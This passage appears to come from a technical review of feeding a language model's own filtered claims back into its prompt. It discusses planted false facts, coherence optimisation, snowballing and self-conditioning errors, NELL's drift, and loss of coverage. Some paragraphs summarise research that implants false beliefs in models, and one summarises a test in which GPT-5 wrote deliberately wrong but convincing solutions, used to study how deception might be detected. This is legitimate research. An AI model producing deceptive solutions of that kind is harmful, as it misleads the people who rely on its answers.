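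Liu and Chu also gave each model its own earlier answer before repeating the question. Accuracy changed by between −4.0 and +2.1 points in five of the six models and fell by 27.6 points in the sixth. Repeating a model's answer back to it therefore helped little, which suggests that a claim helps only if it adds something to the question, such as a related fact.

A model can act on a claim but abandon it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used persuasive prompts to give Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used such facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and in estimates that depended on them only indirectly. But it often abandoned them when told to rely on common sense or when another model argued against them. False facts held up better when the researchers fine-tuned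 the model on documents that treated them as true.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went along with some false facts in its prompt but almost always named the prompt as their source. It acted on a fact without naming the prompt in only 9% of answers to simple questions. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were also unusually prominent in its intermediate activations. The model was then trained on documents about 10,000 other facts, with a prompt stating the relevant fact before each document. After this training, it acted on a fact without naming the prompt in 86% of answers, and the signs of disbelief had largely disappeared. However, the trained model still abandoned a false fact more readily under repeated challenge than a model fine-tuned on that particular fact.

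Both studies used claims that the model had reason to reject, so they probably understate how firmly it would hold its own. A claim bank also only needs the model to use the claims, not defend them, and models use claims readily, sometimes too readily. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) had models write short texts from true and false data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the texts written from false data were only 0.05 points less faithful to their data. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), the best of the selected frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the real answer 50% of the time and the answer suggested by a misleading prompt 40% of the time.

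Whether a model goes along with a falsehood depends heavily on phrasing. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tests several ways of presenting the same 25 falsehoods to Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model went along with 18 of them when the question took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" It went along with only three when the prompt presented the falsehood as a premise. A claim bank resembles the riskier first case, because the program states the claims as background and then asks about something else.

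### Coherence as an objective

Qiu and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that bootstrapping, internal coherence maximization and debate between copies of a model all search, exactly or approximately, for answers that fit together. If a_1, …, a_n are the answers to questions s_1, …, s_n, their coherence is

χ = log₂ P(a_1 | s_1) + log₂ P(a_2 | s_2, a_1) + … + log₂ P(a_n | s_n, a_1, …, a_(n−1))

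A set of answers is more coherent when the earlier answers make each later one more likely. ICM instead scores each answer given all the others. Coherence is never positive, and its absolute value is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in an ideal code. The model can therefore compress coherent sets of answers well.

In the paper's example, one question is which sauce a person puts on burgers, and the other is which sauce they dip fries in. The model assigns these probabilities to the pairs of answers, with the paper's tiny values rounded to zero.

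| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

When each question is asked separately, mustard (0.35) is more likely than mayo (0.30) on burgers, and ketchup is more likely than mayo on fries by the same margin. But mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a joint probability of only 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51, while mayo on both has a joint probability of 0.30 and a coherence of −1.74. Mayo on both is therefore the most coherent pair, even though mayo isn't the most likely answer to either question alone.

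Many questions produce too many combinations of answers to compare, so Qiu and colleagues use *Gibbs sampling*, a standard statistical method. The program starts with some answer to every question. It then picks a question at random, draws a new answer to it with all the other current answers in the prompt, and repeats. In the long run, it visits each set of answers with a probability proportional to 2^(βχ). A higher β favours coherent sets more strongly. In the sauce example, mayo with mayo comes up 30% of the time at β = 1 and 68% of the time at β = 4.

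Reaching the long run can take many draws. If the near-zero entries are 0.001, a program that starts with mustard and ketchup has about one chance in 350 per draw of trying mayo. Raising β lowers that chance.

Simple bootstrapping goes through the questions once, keeps every answer in the prompt and never revises one. Qiu and colleagues prove that it approximates Gibbs sampling when β is close to 1, but this does not show that it improves accuracy. At β = 1, a coherent model that answers questions in sequence gives each answer exactly as often as it would if it saw the question alone, because its probabilities average out over the earlier answers. Bootstrapping would then make the answers agree with each other but leave their average accuracy unchanged, in line with the bound. Any gain in accuracy must come from favouring the likelier answers or from incoherence in the model.

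### What the theory proves

The proofs assume that the order of questions and answers makes no difference. This is true of ideal probabilities but only roughly true of prompts. A further theorem limits how far accuracy on all the questions can differ from accuracy on N labelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

difference ≤ √((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

For a set of answers with a coherence of −100 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 32 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 10 points with 10,000. With no labels, there is no limit. To explain why coherence should help without labels, Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already reflects the correct text it learned from. They prove that the starting model with the best worst-case lower bound on accuracy is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers. They acknowledge that the step from this result to maximising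 coherence alone is a conjecture.

The main experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on sets of 100 school mathematics problems, repeated 100 times. Over 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on these problems and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems outside the set. The model's developers report 44.4% on the same benchmark under a different set-up, so the gain may have come largely from a clearer prompt rather than better mathematics.

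The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, about ten points above the final result. That average overstates the method's performance, because picking the best round requires the correct answers and benefits from luck. Most of the gain came in about the first 20 rounds, after which accuracy levelled off. The researchers suspect that accuracy was limited by the length of the prompt and by how much a model can learn from a prompt without training. Over-optimizing for coherence is a separate problem. In early trials, some runs collapsed into narrow sets of answers, which the researchers think were coherent but inaccurate. Drawing half the new answers from the original prompt reduced the problem. Text also sometimes became unnatural after many rounds, which may be another effect of over-optimization.

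Another experiment tested whether coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged them one at a time, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much related solutions supported each other. It is unclear whether this would work on a model's sincere mistakes, which are the kind that enter a claim bank.

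### Coherent and false

The sauce example gives a reason to doubt that coherence leads to truth, even if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Mayo with mayo has the best chance of being right on both questions, 30% against 17.5%. But its expected number of right answers is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.6, compared with 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7 for mustard with ketchup. Someone who wants as many true claims as possible should therefore not choose the most coherent set.

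A model's real probabilities are not ideal, and the truth can be harder to predict than a mistake. The claims "a slow-worm is a snake", "it has no legs" and "it cannot shed its tail" support one another. In the true account, a slow-worm is a lizard without legs, which is surprising because most lizards have them. A model trained on enough text about slow-worms will still give the true account a higher probability, but for a model trained mostly on the misconception, the snake version will be both more likely and more coherent.

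Qiu and colleagues address this objection using the example of conspiracy theories. They answer that pretraining includes so much accurate text that most consistent falsehoods conflict with something the model has learned. This is plausible for isolated fabrications, but less convincing for misconceptions that people repeat together with their supporting claims. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the model's knowledge is enough to single out the truth.

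Potash's measurements show that coherence is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In every model, answers that strongly violated the equation had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times those of nearly coherent answers. But GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, was still off by 0.34 in log-odds on average, about four times its average incoherence of 0.08. A user of a claim bank could run the same check without labels by asking the model for the probability of an answer on its own, given a claim, and given the claim's negation. If these three probabilities are inconsistent with the model's confidence in the claim, at least one of the four estimates is wrong, though all four may be wrong even when they are consistent.

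## How a false claim in the prompt produces further errors

If "A slow-worm is a snake" gets past the filter, the next prompt presents it as a fact. It can then cause further errors by three routes:

- *Repetition*: the model states the claim again, perhaps in other words. This is the copying effect that Liu and Chu measured.
- *Inference*: the model derives new false claims from it, such as "A slow-worm cannot shed its tail". BeliefBank's model did this with its false belief about poodles.
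- *Inflated confidence*: the model gives the claim a higher score because it is already in the prompt, and may do the same for claims that agree with it.

Repetition and inference add false claims to the model's output, but the filter can still reject them. Inflated confidence damages the filter itself. A perfectly coherent reasoner who takes everything in the bank B as given must accept that

P(c | B) = 1, for every claim c in B

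whether c is true or false. A score of this kind only shows that the claim is in the bank. Real models sometimes doubt what a prompt tells them, so the effect on them is weaker, but it still favours false claims. A true claim at 0.95 would pass a threshold of 0.8 anyway, while a false claim at 0.6 passes only if something raises its score. A stricter threshold doesn't help once false claims score as high as true ones.

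### A model of the loop

A small calculation shows how much depends on the filter. Let e be the share of claims in the bank that are false, and suppose the program replaces the whole bank each round. With no bank, 20% of the model's new claims are false. False claims in the bank raise that error rate to

r = 0.2 + 0.5e

where the term 0.5e covers repetition and inference together. The filter passes 80% of true claims and a share b of false ones, so the false share of the next bank is

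e′ = b × r / (b × r + 0.8 × (1 − r))

The table compares a filter that always passes 10% of false claims with one that passes 60% of them once the bank is in view. The first round is the same for both because the bank is still empty.

| After round | False share, 10% pass | False share, 60% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 26.8% |
| eventually | 3.3% | 27.8% |

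With the sound filter, feeding claims back barely increases the share of false claims. Even if the bank's false claims had twice the effect, so that r = 0.2 + e, the false share would settle at only 3.7%. With inflated confidence, the bank ends up with a larger false share than the model's unfiltered output with no bank, which was 20% false. The two shares would be equal if 47% of false claims passed the filter. If r were 0.2 + e with inflated confidence, the bank's false share would keep rising until every claim was false.

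Some of the assumptions behind these results are generous and others are harsh. The calculation ignores any help from true claims. If the bank lowered the basic error rate from 20% to 15%, the inflated case would settle at 20%, so the loop would bring no improvement. Inflation would probably also let more true claims through, but even if 95% of them passed, the false share would be 22%.

The pass rate for false claims may also be higher than 10%. At the rates in BTProp's score table for a threshold of 0.9, the bank would settle at 16% false. But a bank with few false claims may not inflate scores much. If the pass rate for false claims were 0.1 + e, the bank would settle at about 5% false. If it were 0.1 + 2.5e, up to a maximum of 60%, the false share would rise to the same 28% as before.

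The obvious remedy is to leave the bank out of the prompt that scores each claim. The bank can then affect what the model generates but not how it is scored. The scoring prompt is also shorter and takes less compute, but true claims in the bank can no longer help expose false ones. A program could instead show the rest of the bank and hide only the claim it is scoring, but the false claims "A slow-worm is a snake" and "A slow-worm cannot shed its tail" would then support each other. Neither method catches a false claim that the model was already confident about in the first round.

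### Snowballing hallucinations

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence for separate scoring. The paper introduced three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false claim. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had therefore made many claims that they could recognise as false, to support answers they had already given.

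This is the inference route within a single answer. If a filter caught mistakes at the same rates, it would pass 33% of ChatGPT's false claims and 13% of GPT-4's. The GPT-4 figure is close to the sound filter's rate in the calculation above, but the questions were chosen to provoke this failure, so the mistakes may have been unusually easy to recognise. The claims in a claim bank also come before the question, so they can't be attempts to justify a wrong answer to it.

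When an answer contains several errors, the first may have caused the others, or the model may know little about the subject. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers replace the first error with the right answer in one version and with a different wrong answer in another, then have the model continue from each. The second version controls for the effect of interrupting the text. A user could do the same with a suspect claim in a bank of claims to find out how many later errors depend on it.

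### Self-conditioning in long tasks

Errors can also accumulate independently, as in the earlier example of twenty claims at 0.95. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier mistakes raise the error rate at later steps, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, choosing what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong.

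Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models handled long prompts better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But even these models got worse as the number of errors increased.

Carrying a wrong total forward can't explain this, because of how the answers were scored. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to continue an error-filled history with more errors. If so, a false claim could also cause errors on unrelated subjects. But the experiment used long histories of near-identical answers, sometimes all of them wrong. A bank of varied claims that is 3% false is a much weaker signal that the text is unreliable.

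Shortening the history improved accuracy because each answer depended only on the latest total. Cutting a claim bank may remove useful facts, but the result is still a reason to put only a few relevant claims in each prompt. Telling the model to recheck its earlier work helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text then filled their context windows. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on barely benefited, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

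When Qwen3 reasoned without that instruction, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step didn't have this effect, so Qwen3's training may matter. Sinha and colleagues also noticed that Qwen3's reasoning didn't refer to its earlier answers.

### Contextual drag in reasoning models

Reasoning before answering doesn't always prevent the errors caused by false claims in a claim bank. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Across eight tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and sometimes by much more.

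The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a version of the MMLU test and the task closest to factual claims. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt contained repeated statements that the draft was wrong.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.6 | 42.3 | 31.6 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.9 | 22.7 | 12.8 | 50.8 |
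| Nemotron-32B | 67.2 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.6 | 40.5 | 22.0 | 80.5 |

The researchers used only questions that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the drops would be smaller on ordinary questions. Stronger models also had smaller drops. On competition mathematics, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about four, although each competition had only 10 to 21 problems.

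Marking the draft as wrong raised three of the four models above their unaided accuracy, probably because it ruled out one of the possible answers. This suggests that a claim bank could store known errors, labelled as errors. The warning worked less well in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24 and has no answer options to eliminate. Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the puzzles unaided, 43.4% with a wrong draft and 60.5% when the prompt marked the draft as wrong. Its new solutions also resembled the draft in structure more than its unaided ones did. Repeating a claim in the prompt can therefore affect how a model approaches a problem even when the model doesn't copy the answer.

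Qwen3 models reasoned in both studies but resisted earlier mistakes in only one. This is probably because they could work out the answer from the original numbers in the running-total task, whereas Cheng and colleagues told them to examine the draft and allowed them to reuse sound ideas. Removing the instruction to check the draft didn't help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nemotron-32B scored 66.8% unaided, 49.4% with a draft to check and 39.4% with a draft but no instruction to check it. Reasoning seems to protect a model when it can reach the answer without using the faulty context. A model is meant to use a claim bank, so this setup is closer to Cheng and colleagues' study than to the running-total task.

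A wrong draft is more harmful than most banks would be, because it is a complete wrong solution to the question the model has to answer, with nothing correct to contradict it. When Cheng and colleagues mixed right and wrong drafts, the right ones generally improved accuracy, and models struggled mainly when wrong drafts outnumbered right ones. A bank with one false claim in twenty should therefore do much less damage, unless that claim bears directly on the question.

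In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B ran in a loop, with its latest answer used as the draft for its next attempt. Accuracy gradually declined with each round, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers steadily improved accuracy. The loop didn't filter the answers, so the decline shows what can happen when a program feeds every answer back to the model.

Filtering the draft improved accuracy. The model wrote a general plan for the problem before it saw any draft, then used the plan to keep only the correct and useful steps. On GPQA, this raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 34.2% to 58.4%, slightly above the 57.6% it scored without a draft. Asking the model to revise the draft instead lowered its accuracy to 27.0%. On a test of reasoning about code, Qwen3-32B still scored about 13 points lower with the filtered draft than without a draft. Checking a draft against a plan written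 before the model saw it is close to scoring claims without the bank. A filter that only restores unaided accuracy is no better than throwing the draft away, and it takes at least twice as much computation.

Training had a similar trade-off. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to start afresh when it found an error in a draft and to reuse the draft when it didn't. When the prompt contained one wrong draft, this training raised accuracy by 2 to 23 points on four mathematics competitions, but accuracy stayed below the level without a draft. The trained model also used correct drafts less. That would be a serious drawback with a claim bank, where most claims are true.

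### Repeated mistakes and rising confidence

The experiments so far measured accuracy. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, also measured how much planted mistakes narrow the range of a model's answers, which is relevant to confidence. They asked seven small open models GPQA questions after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already given the same wrong answer several times. They picked the planted answer at random from the wrong options.

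If the planted answer had no effect, the model would choose it in about a third of its mistakes, since three of the four options are wrong. The table shows the actual share. It also gives the entropy of the answers over 50 attempts per question, which is 0 if all attempts agree and 2 if they are spread evenly over the four options.

| Model | Mistakes matching the planted answer: 2 copies | 10 copies | Entropy: no copies | 2 copies | 10 copies |
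|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The fall in entropy is the best evidence here for inflated confidence. An estimator based on agreement among samples would give a higher confidence score as entropy fell. After ten copies, Gemma-2-9B gave the same answer in all 50 attempts at each question, which would produce the highest possible score. Entropy also fell when the planted answer was correct, so the fall doesn't show whether the model's answer is right. Nam and colleagues didn't measure P(True), which might respond differently.

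A bank of varied claims seldom contains a direct answer to the next question, let alone ten copies of it. The experiment is much more like rescoring an old claim with the bank in the prompt, because the prompt then includes the claim being judged. Paraphrases can act as the extra copies. If the bank holds "A slow-worm is a snake", "Slow-worms are snakes" and "The slow-worm is a kind of snake", it contains the same mistake three times. Removing near-duplicates is easy and helps prevent this repetition.

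*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models acting as agents often repeat a command they have just seen fail. When the error message quoted the failed command, the agent became about twice as likely to repeat it. A second failure of the same command strengthened the effect by 3.33 nats, or a factor of about 28 in probability. A program that lists rejected claims in the prompt as a warning similarly risks making the model repeat them.

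Answering a question reliably only partly protects a model from a false claim in the prompt. In a test of spatial reasoning, planted mistakes reduced accuracy by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The correlation between accuracy on a question before and after two planted mistakes was 0.73 for Gemini but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 could fail questions it had been answering reliably.

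Nam and colleagues also tried training models on questions with planted mistakes, rewarding correct answers. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, with three planted mistakes in the conversation. It scored 62.2% after this training and 55.8% after the same kind of training without planted mistakes. The gain disappeared when the mistakes were the model's own, with both versions scoring 74.6% over three successive attempts. Some other models and tests showed gains, but most were small.

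The researchers point out that a model's own mistake often means it couldn't solve the problem in the first place, so learning to ignore bad context isn't enough. This limits how much such training could help with a claim bank, because the model itself produced the bank's false claims and scored them highly. If it ignored them, it would often make the same mistakes again.

### Drift in the Never-Ending Language Learner

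*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes NELL, a program built before large language models. Over many rounds, NELL collected facts from web pages and used them to learn how to find more. It began with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, each with 10 to 15 examples. It accepted a candidate fact if one of its methods gave it a probability above 0.9 or if several methods proposed it. It rejected some contradictions, such as putting one thing in two categories that exclude each other. It never removed a fact it had accepted, so a false one could keep affecting what it learned.

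NELL accepted 242,453 facts in 67 days. The researchers checked 100 from each third of the run.

| Iterations | Facts accepted | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

At these rates, about 64,000 of the accepted facts were false, and half of those came from the last third of the run. Some of the decline may have occurred because NELL found the easy facts first. But the design also let errors breed more errors. One of its methods learned phrases such as "mayor of X" from facts already accepted, then gave a new candidate the probability

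p = 1 − 0.5^c

where c is the number of accepted phrases that pointed to it. Four phrases gave 0.94, enough to pass on their own. The formula treated the phrases as independent evidence, although all of them could stem from the same mistake. One of the published examples lists Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland. Phrases that NELL learned from such an error would fit other airports too, and several of them together would give another airport a high probability of being a city. This is inflated confidence in a system with no prompt at all, and it happened even though the web kept supplying new information.

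Carlson and colleagues recommended recording the evidence for every belief. A claim bank could do the same by storing which claims were in the prompt used to generate each new one. If someone later finds that "A slow-worm is a snake" is false, the program can remove it and rescore every claim generated from a prompt that contained it. The record also shows when two claims that seem to support each other have a common origin. But if every prompt contains the whole bank, every new claim depends on every old one, so the program would have to rescore nearly everything. Records are much more useful when each prompt contains only a few claims, as in BeliefBank, which used three.

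NELL's developers also planned 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day to keep it on track, though they used little of it in this run. Even a small sample can reveal serious drift if, after each round, a person checks 20 randomly chosen claims against an outside source and stops the loop when three or more are false. In the calculation above, this check would stop the loop about 95% of the time for the bank that is 28% false and only about 3% of the time for the bank that is 3.3% false. The sample has to come from the newest claims, because an average over a bank that keeps its old claims hides recent decline. NELL's overall accuracy was still 74% when only 57% of its latest facts were correct.

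## How coverage narrows

Even if every claim in a claim bank is true, the bank can make a model's answers worse by gradually narrowing what they cover. The filter drops true claims that the model is unsure about, and the claims it keeps steer new text towards the same subjects and wording. Both effects compound with repetition because each round starts from the claims kept in the last one.

### True claims lost at the filter

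Suppose a model can produce 100 true claims about a subject, 60 of them well known and 40 obscure, and is less confident about the obscure ones.

| True claims | Generated | Share that passes | In the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Obscure | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 62% | 62 |

Obscure claims make up 40% of what the model could say but only 13% of the bank. This can happen even with a well-calibrated model, if it is only about 60% sure of most obscure claims and the bank requires 80% confidence.

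Models do tend to be more confident on well-known topics. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They counted how many Wikipedia articles mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. On films and songs, models were more confident when this count was high, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.61. On basketball players, confidence and the count were hardly related. The correlations were much weaker among correct answers alone, at 0.29 or less on films and songs. Ni and colleagues explain that most correct answers involved well-known pairings and had uniformly high confidence, which left little variation to measure. The study therefore supports the direction of the effect in the table but not its size.

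The researchers also used popularity to correct the scores. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050. In a claim bank, this correction would remove many popular mistakes, but it would probably also lower the scores of true but obscure claims.

Some of the penalty may come from unfamiliar names. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that models assign lower probability to the names of little-known people, places and things than to famous names. A score built from token probabilities could therefore be lower for a true claim because it contains an unfamiliar name.

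Other obscure claims don't reach the filter because the model almost never generates them, so lowering the threshold can't recover them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measures where the correct answer ranked among the model's candidates for the next token when the model was confidently wrong. The median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts, but for obscure facts it was 16 in a Qwen model and 42 in Mistral-7B. For about a third of Mistral's errors, the correct answer was not among the first 100 candidates.

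### The pull of earlier text

Nam and colleagues, who planted wrong answers in conversations, also tested requests with no single right answer. They sampled 50 responses to each query, picked one at random, and sampled 50 more with that response in the prompt. It appeared either as a suggestion from the user or, repeated two or five times, as the model's own earlier reply. The table shows the average number of distinct responses per 50 samples across 95 queries from PRISM, a collection of requests from real users.

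| Model | Query alone | 2 copies | 5 copies | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 | 28.1 |

One query asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days. After receiving five copies of an earlier response, Gemini gave the same text 44 times out of 50.

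These counts treat two responses as distinct even if they differ by only one character, so they measure wording more than content. A separate measure scores how similar responses are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Gemini's average similarity rose from 0.85 to 0.98 after five copies. GPT-4.1's rose from 0.88 to 0.92 after a user's suggestion, although its count of distinct responses barely changed. Claude's fell from 0.87 to 0.83 in the same condition, so a suggestion sometimes broadens the output.

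An accurate bank doesn't guarantee varied output, because correct examples can also narrow it. For five programming problems, Nam and colleagues gave the models a working solution that took an unusual approach. With five copies of the solution, the number of distinct programs Claude wrote in 50 attempts fell on four of the problems (from 13 to 1, 3 to 1, 27 to 1 and 45 to 4) but rose from 8 to 16 on the fifth.

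Five copies of one reply to the same question are a much harsher test than a bank of different claims, because a model may treat the copies as a pattern to continue. Two copies had a far smaller effect on Claude and Gemini, while GPT-4.1 changed little with either two or five. The five-copy results are best read as a rough upper limit on how much a varied bank would narrow coverage.

The instruction that goes with the earlier text also matters. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked models for things such as a capital city in Africa. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro averaged only two to three meaningfully different responses in ten independent attempts. When the researchers kept all the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, the models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. A system prompt that asked for novel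 answers without showing the earlier ones helped only slightly. *G2* (2025) also reports that variety increases greatly when a model is shown its previous outputs and asked for something different, but that variety and quality are hard to maximise together.

A program could use a claim bank in the same way, by asking the model for true claims that are not yet in the bank. The model would then have to draw on facts it recalls less reliably, so more of the new claims would probably be false.

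### Compounding over rounds

How much the bank narrows depends on how closely new claims follow its current mix. Suppose the program replaces the whole bank each round, and the filter always passes 90% of well-known truths and 20% of obscure ones. The table shows what share of the bank's true claims are obscure if all, half or none of the new claims have the same mix as the previous bank. The remaining new claims have the model's original mix, which is 40% obscure.

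| After round | All follow the bank | Half follow it | None follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 7.4% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| eventually | 0% | 6.3% | 12.9% |

In the first case, the filter passes 62% of true claims in round 1, 81% in round 2 and 88% in round 3. The acceptance rate rises only because the model stops producing claims the filter is likely to reject, but someone watching the rate would think the loop was improving.

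Rescoring old claims can narrow the bank even if the bank doesn't influence new claims. If scores varied independently between rounds and one failure removed a claim, an obscure true claim would have a 0.8% chance of lasting three rounds, compared with 73% for a well-known one. Real scores vary less between rounds than this assumes. A bank that never removes claims avoids this loss, but its additions can still become increasingly alike.

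Similar narrowing happens when models train on their own output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) follows groups of models through ten rounds of this training and finds that using several different models lessens the decline. Narrowing caused by a prompt is easier to undo, because the lost claims become available again when the program clears the bank.

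### Recall against a reference list

With a list of the facts that an answer should contain, coverage is easy to define:

recall = facts on the list that the output covers / all facts on the list

Deciding whether the output covers a fact is harder. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that a reference fact may follow only from several claims together. Twenty claims form about a million combinations, too many to check one by one.

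*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds the list automatically from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact's relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and a weighted version of recall gives more credit for facts with high ratings. Models covered important facts better than they covered the full list. For a claim bank, weighting can hide the loss one is looking for. If three facts have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 and the bank loses only the last, plain recall falls to 67% but weighted recall only to 90%, so both are worth reporting.

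A list of facts drawn from documents may be incomplete. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoided this problem by asking models to explain strategy in Formula 1 races, where timing data establish all the relevant facts, such as the laps on which a driver stopped. On the Portuguese questions, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models (89% of its claims were correct) but covered only 46% of the facts, and it had the lowest F1 score, which combines precision and coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision (82%) but covered 84% of the facts and had the highest F1 score, though Grok came first on the English questions.

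Asking for a complete answer didn't help. When Santillana told five models to state every fact they could support, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

### F1@K and rising precision

Most subjects have no complete list. Wei and colleagues, who created the LongFact collection of questions that need long answers, instead compared the number of correct claims with a target, K. If an outside check supports S claims in an answer and fails to support N, then

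precision = S / (S + N)

recall@K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

and F1@K is 0 when S is 0. In this invented example, K is 20 and a loop gradually removes every error.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | Recall@20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bank | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 12 | 1 | 92% | 60% | 73% |
| After round 3 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 46% |

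Precision alone would rate the last answer perfect, although it has lost ten of its 16 correct claims.

The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers, so including a model that makes many claims can lower the other models' scores. Someone testing a loop should set K before the first round and not change it.

F1@K also ignores what the claims are about. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) describes a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. That answer would score well on F1@K but tell the reader almost nothing about Wildes.

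Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only for precision during training raised its precision from 45.0% to 69.7% and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for more supported claims raised precision to 74.5% and the number of supported claims to 38.3, but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%. The extra claims were often true generalities that had little to do with the question. A claim bank ranked by confidence could also favor generalities, since it is easy to be sure of them.

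### Counts of distinct claims

One can also measure variety directly, by grouping claims that mean the same and counting the groups. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, use a count that gives less weight to rare groups:

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i × ln p_i)

where p_i is the share of claims in group i. If ten different claims each make up a tenth of the output, D is 10. If one of them makes up 55% and the other nine 5% each, D is about 5.3, so the output is only as varied as one with about five equally common claims. The same formula works for subjects: a slow-worm bank might hold 40 distinct claims, nearly all of them about anatomy.

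Wright and colleagues applied the measure to 70 million claims that 27 models made about 155 topics. Variety generally rose between models released in late 2022 and those released in 2025, with Qwen models the main exception. This is evidence against a general decline in the variety of model output, but it compares successive models and doesn't show what happens when one model's claims go back into its prompt. The top 40 web pages from a Google search were still more varied, scoring at least 18.7% higher than GPT-5, the most varied model. Giving models search results raised variety by about 70% on average. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

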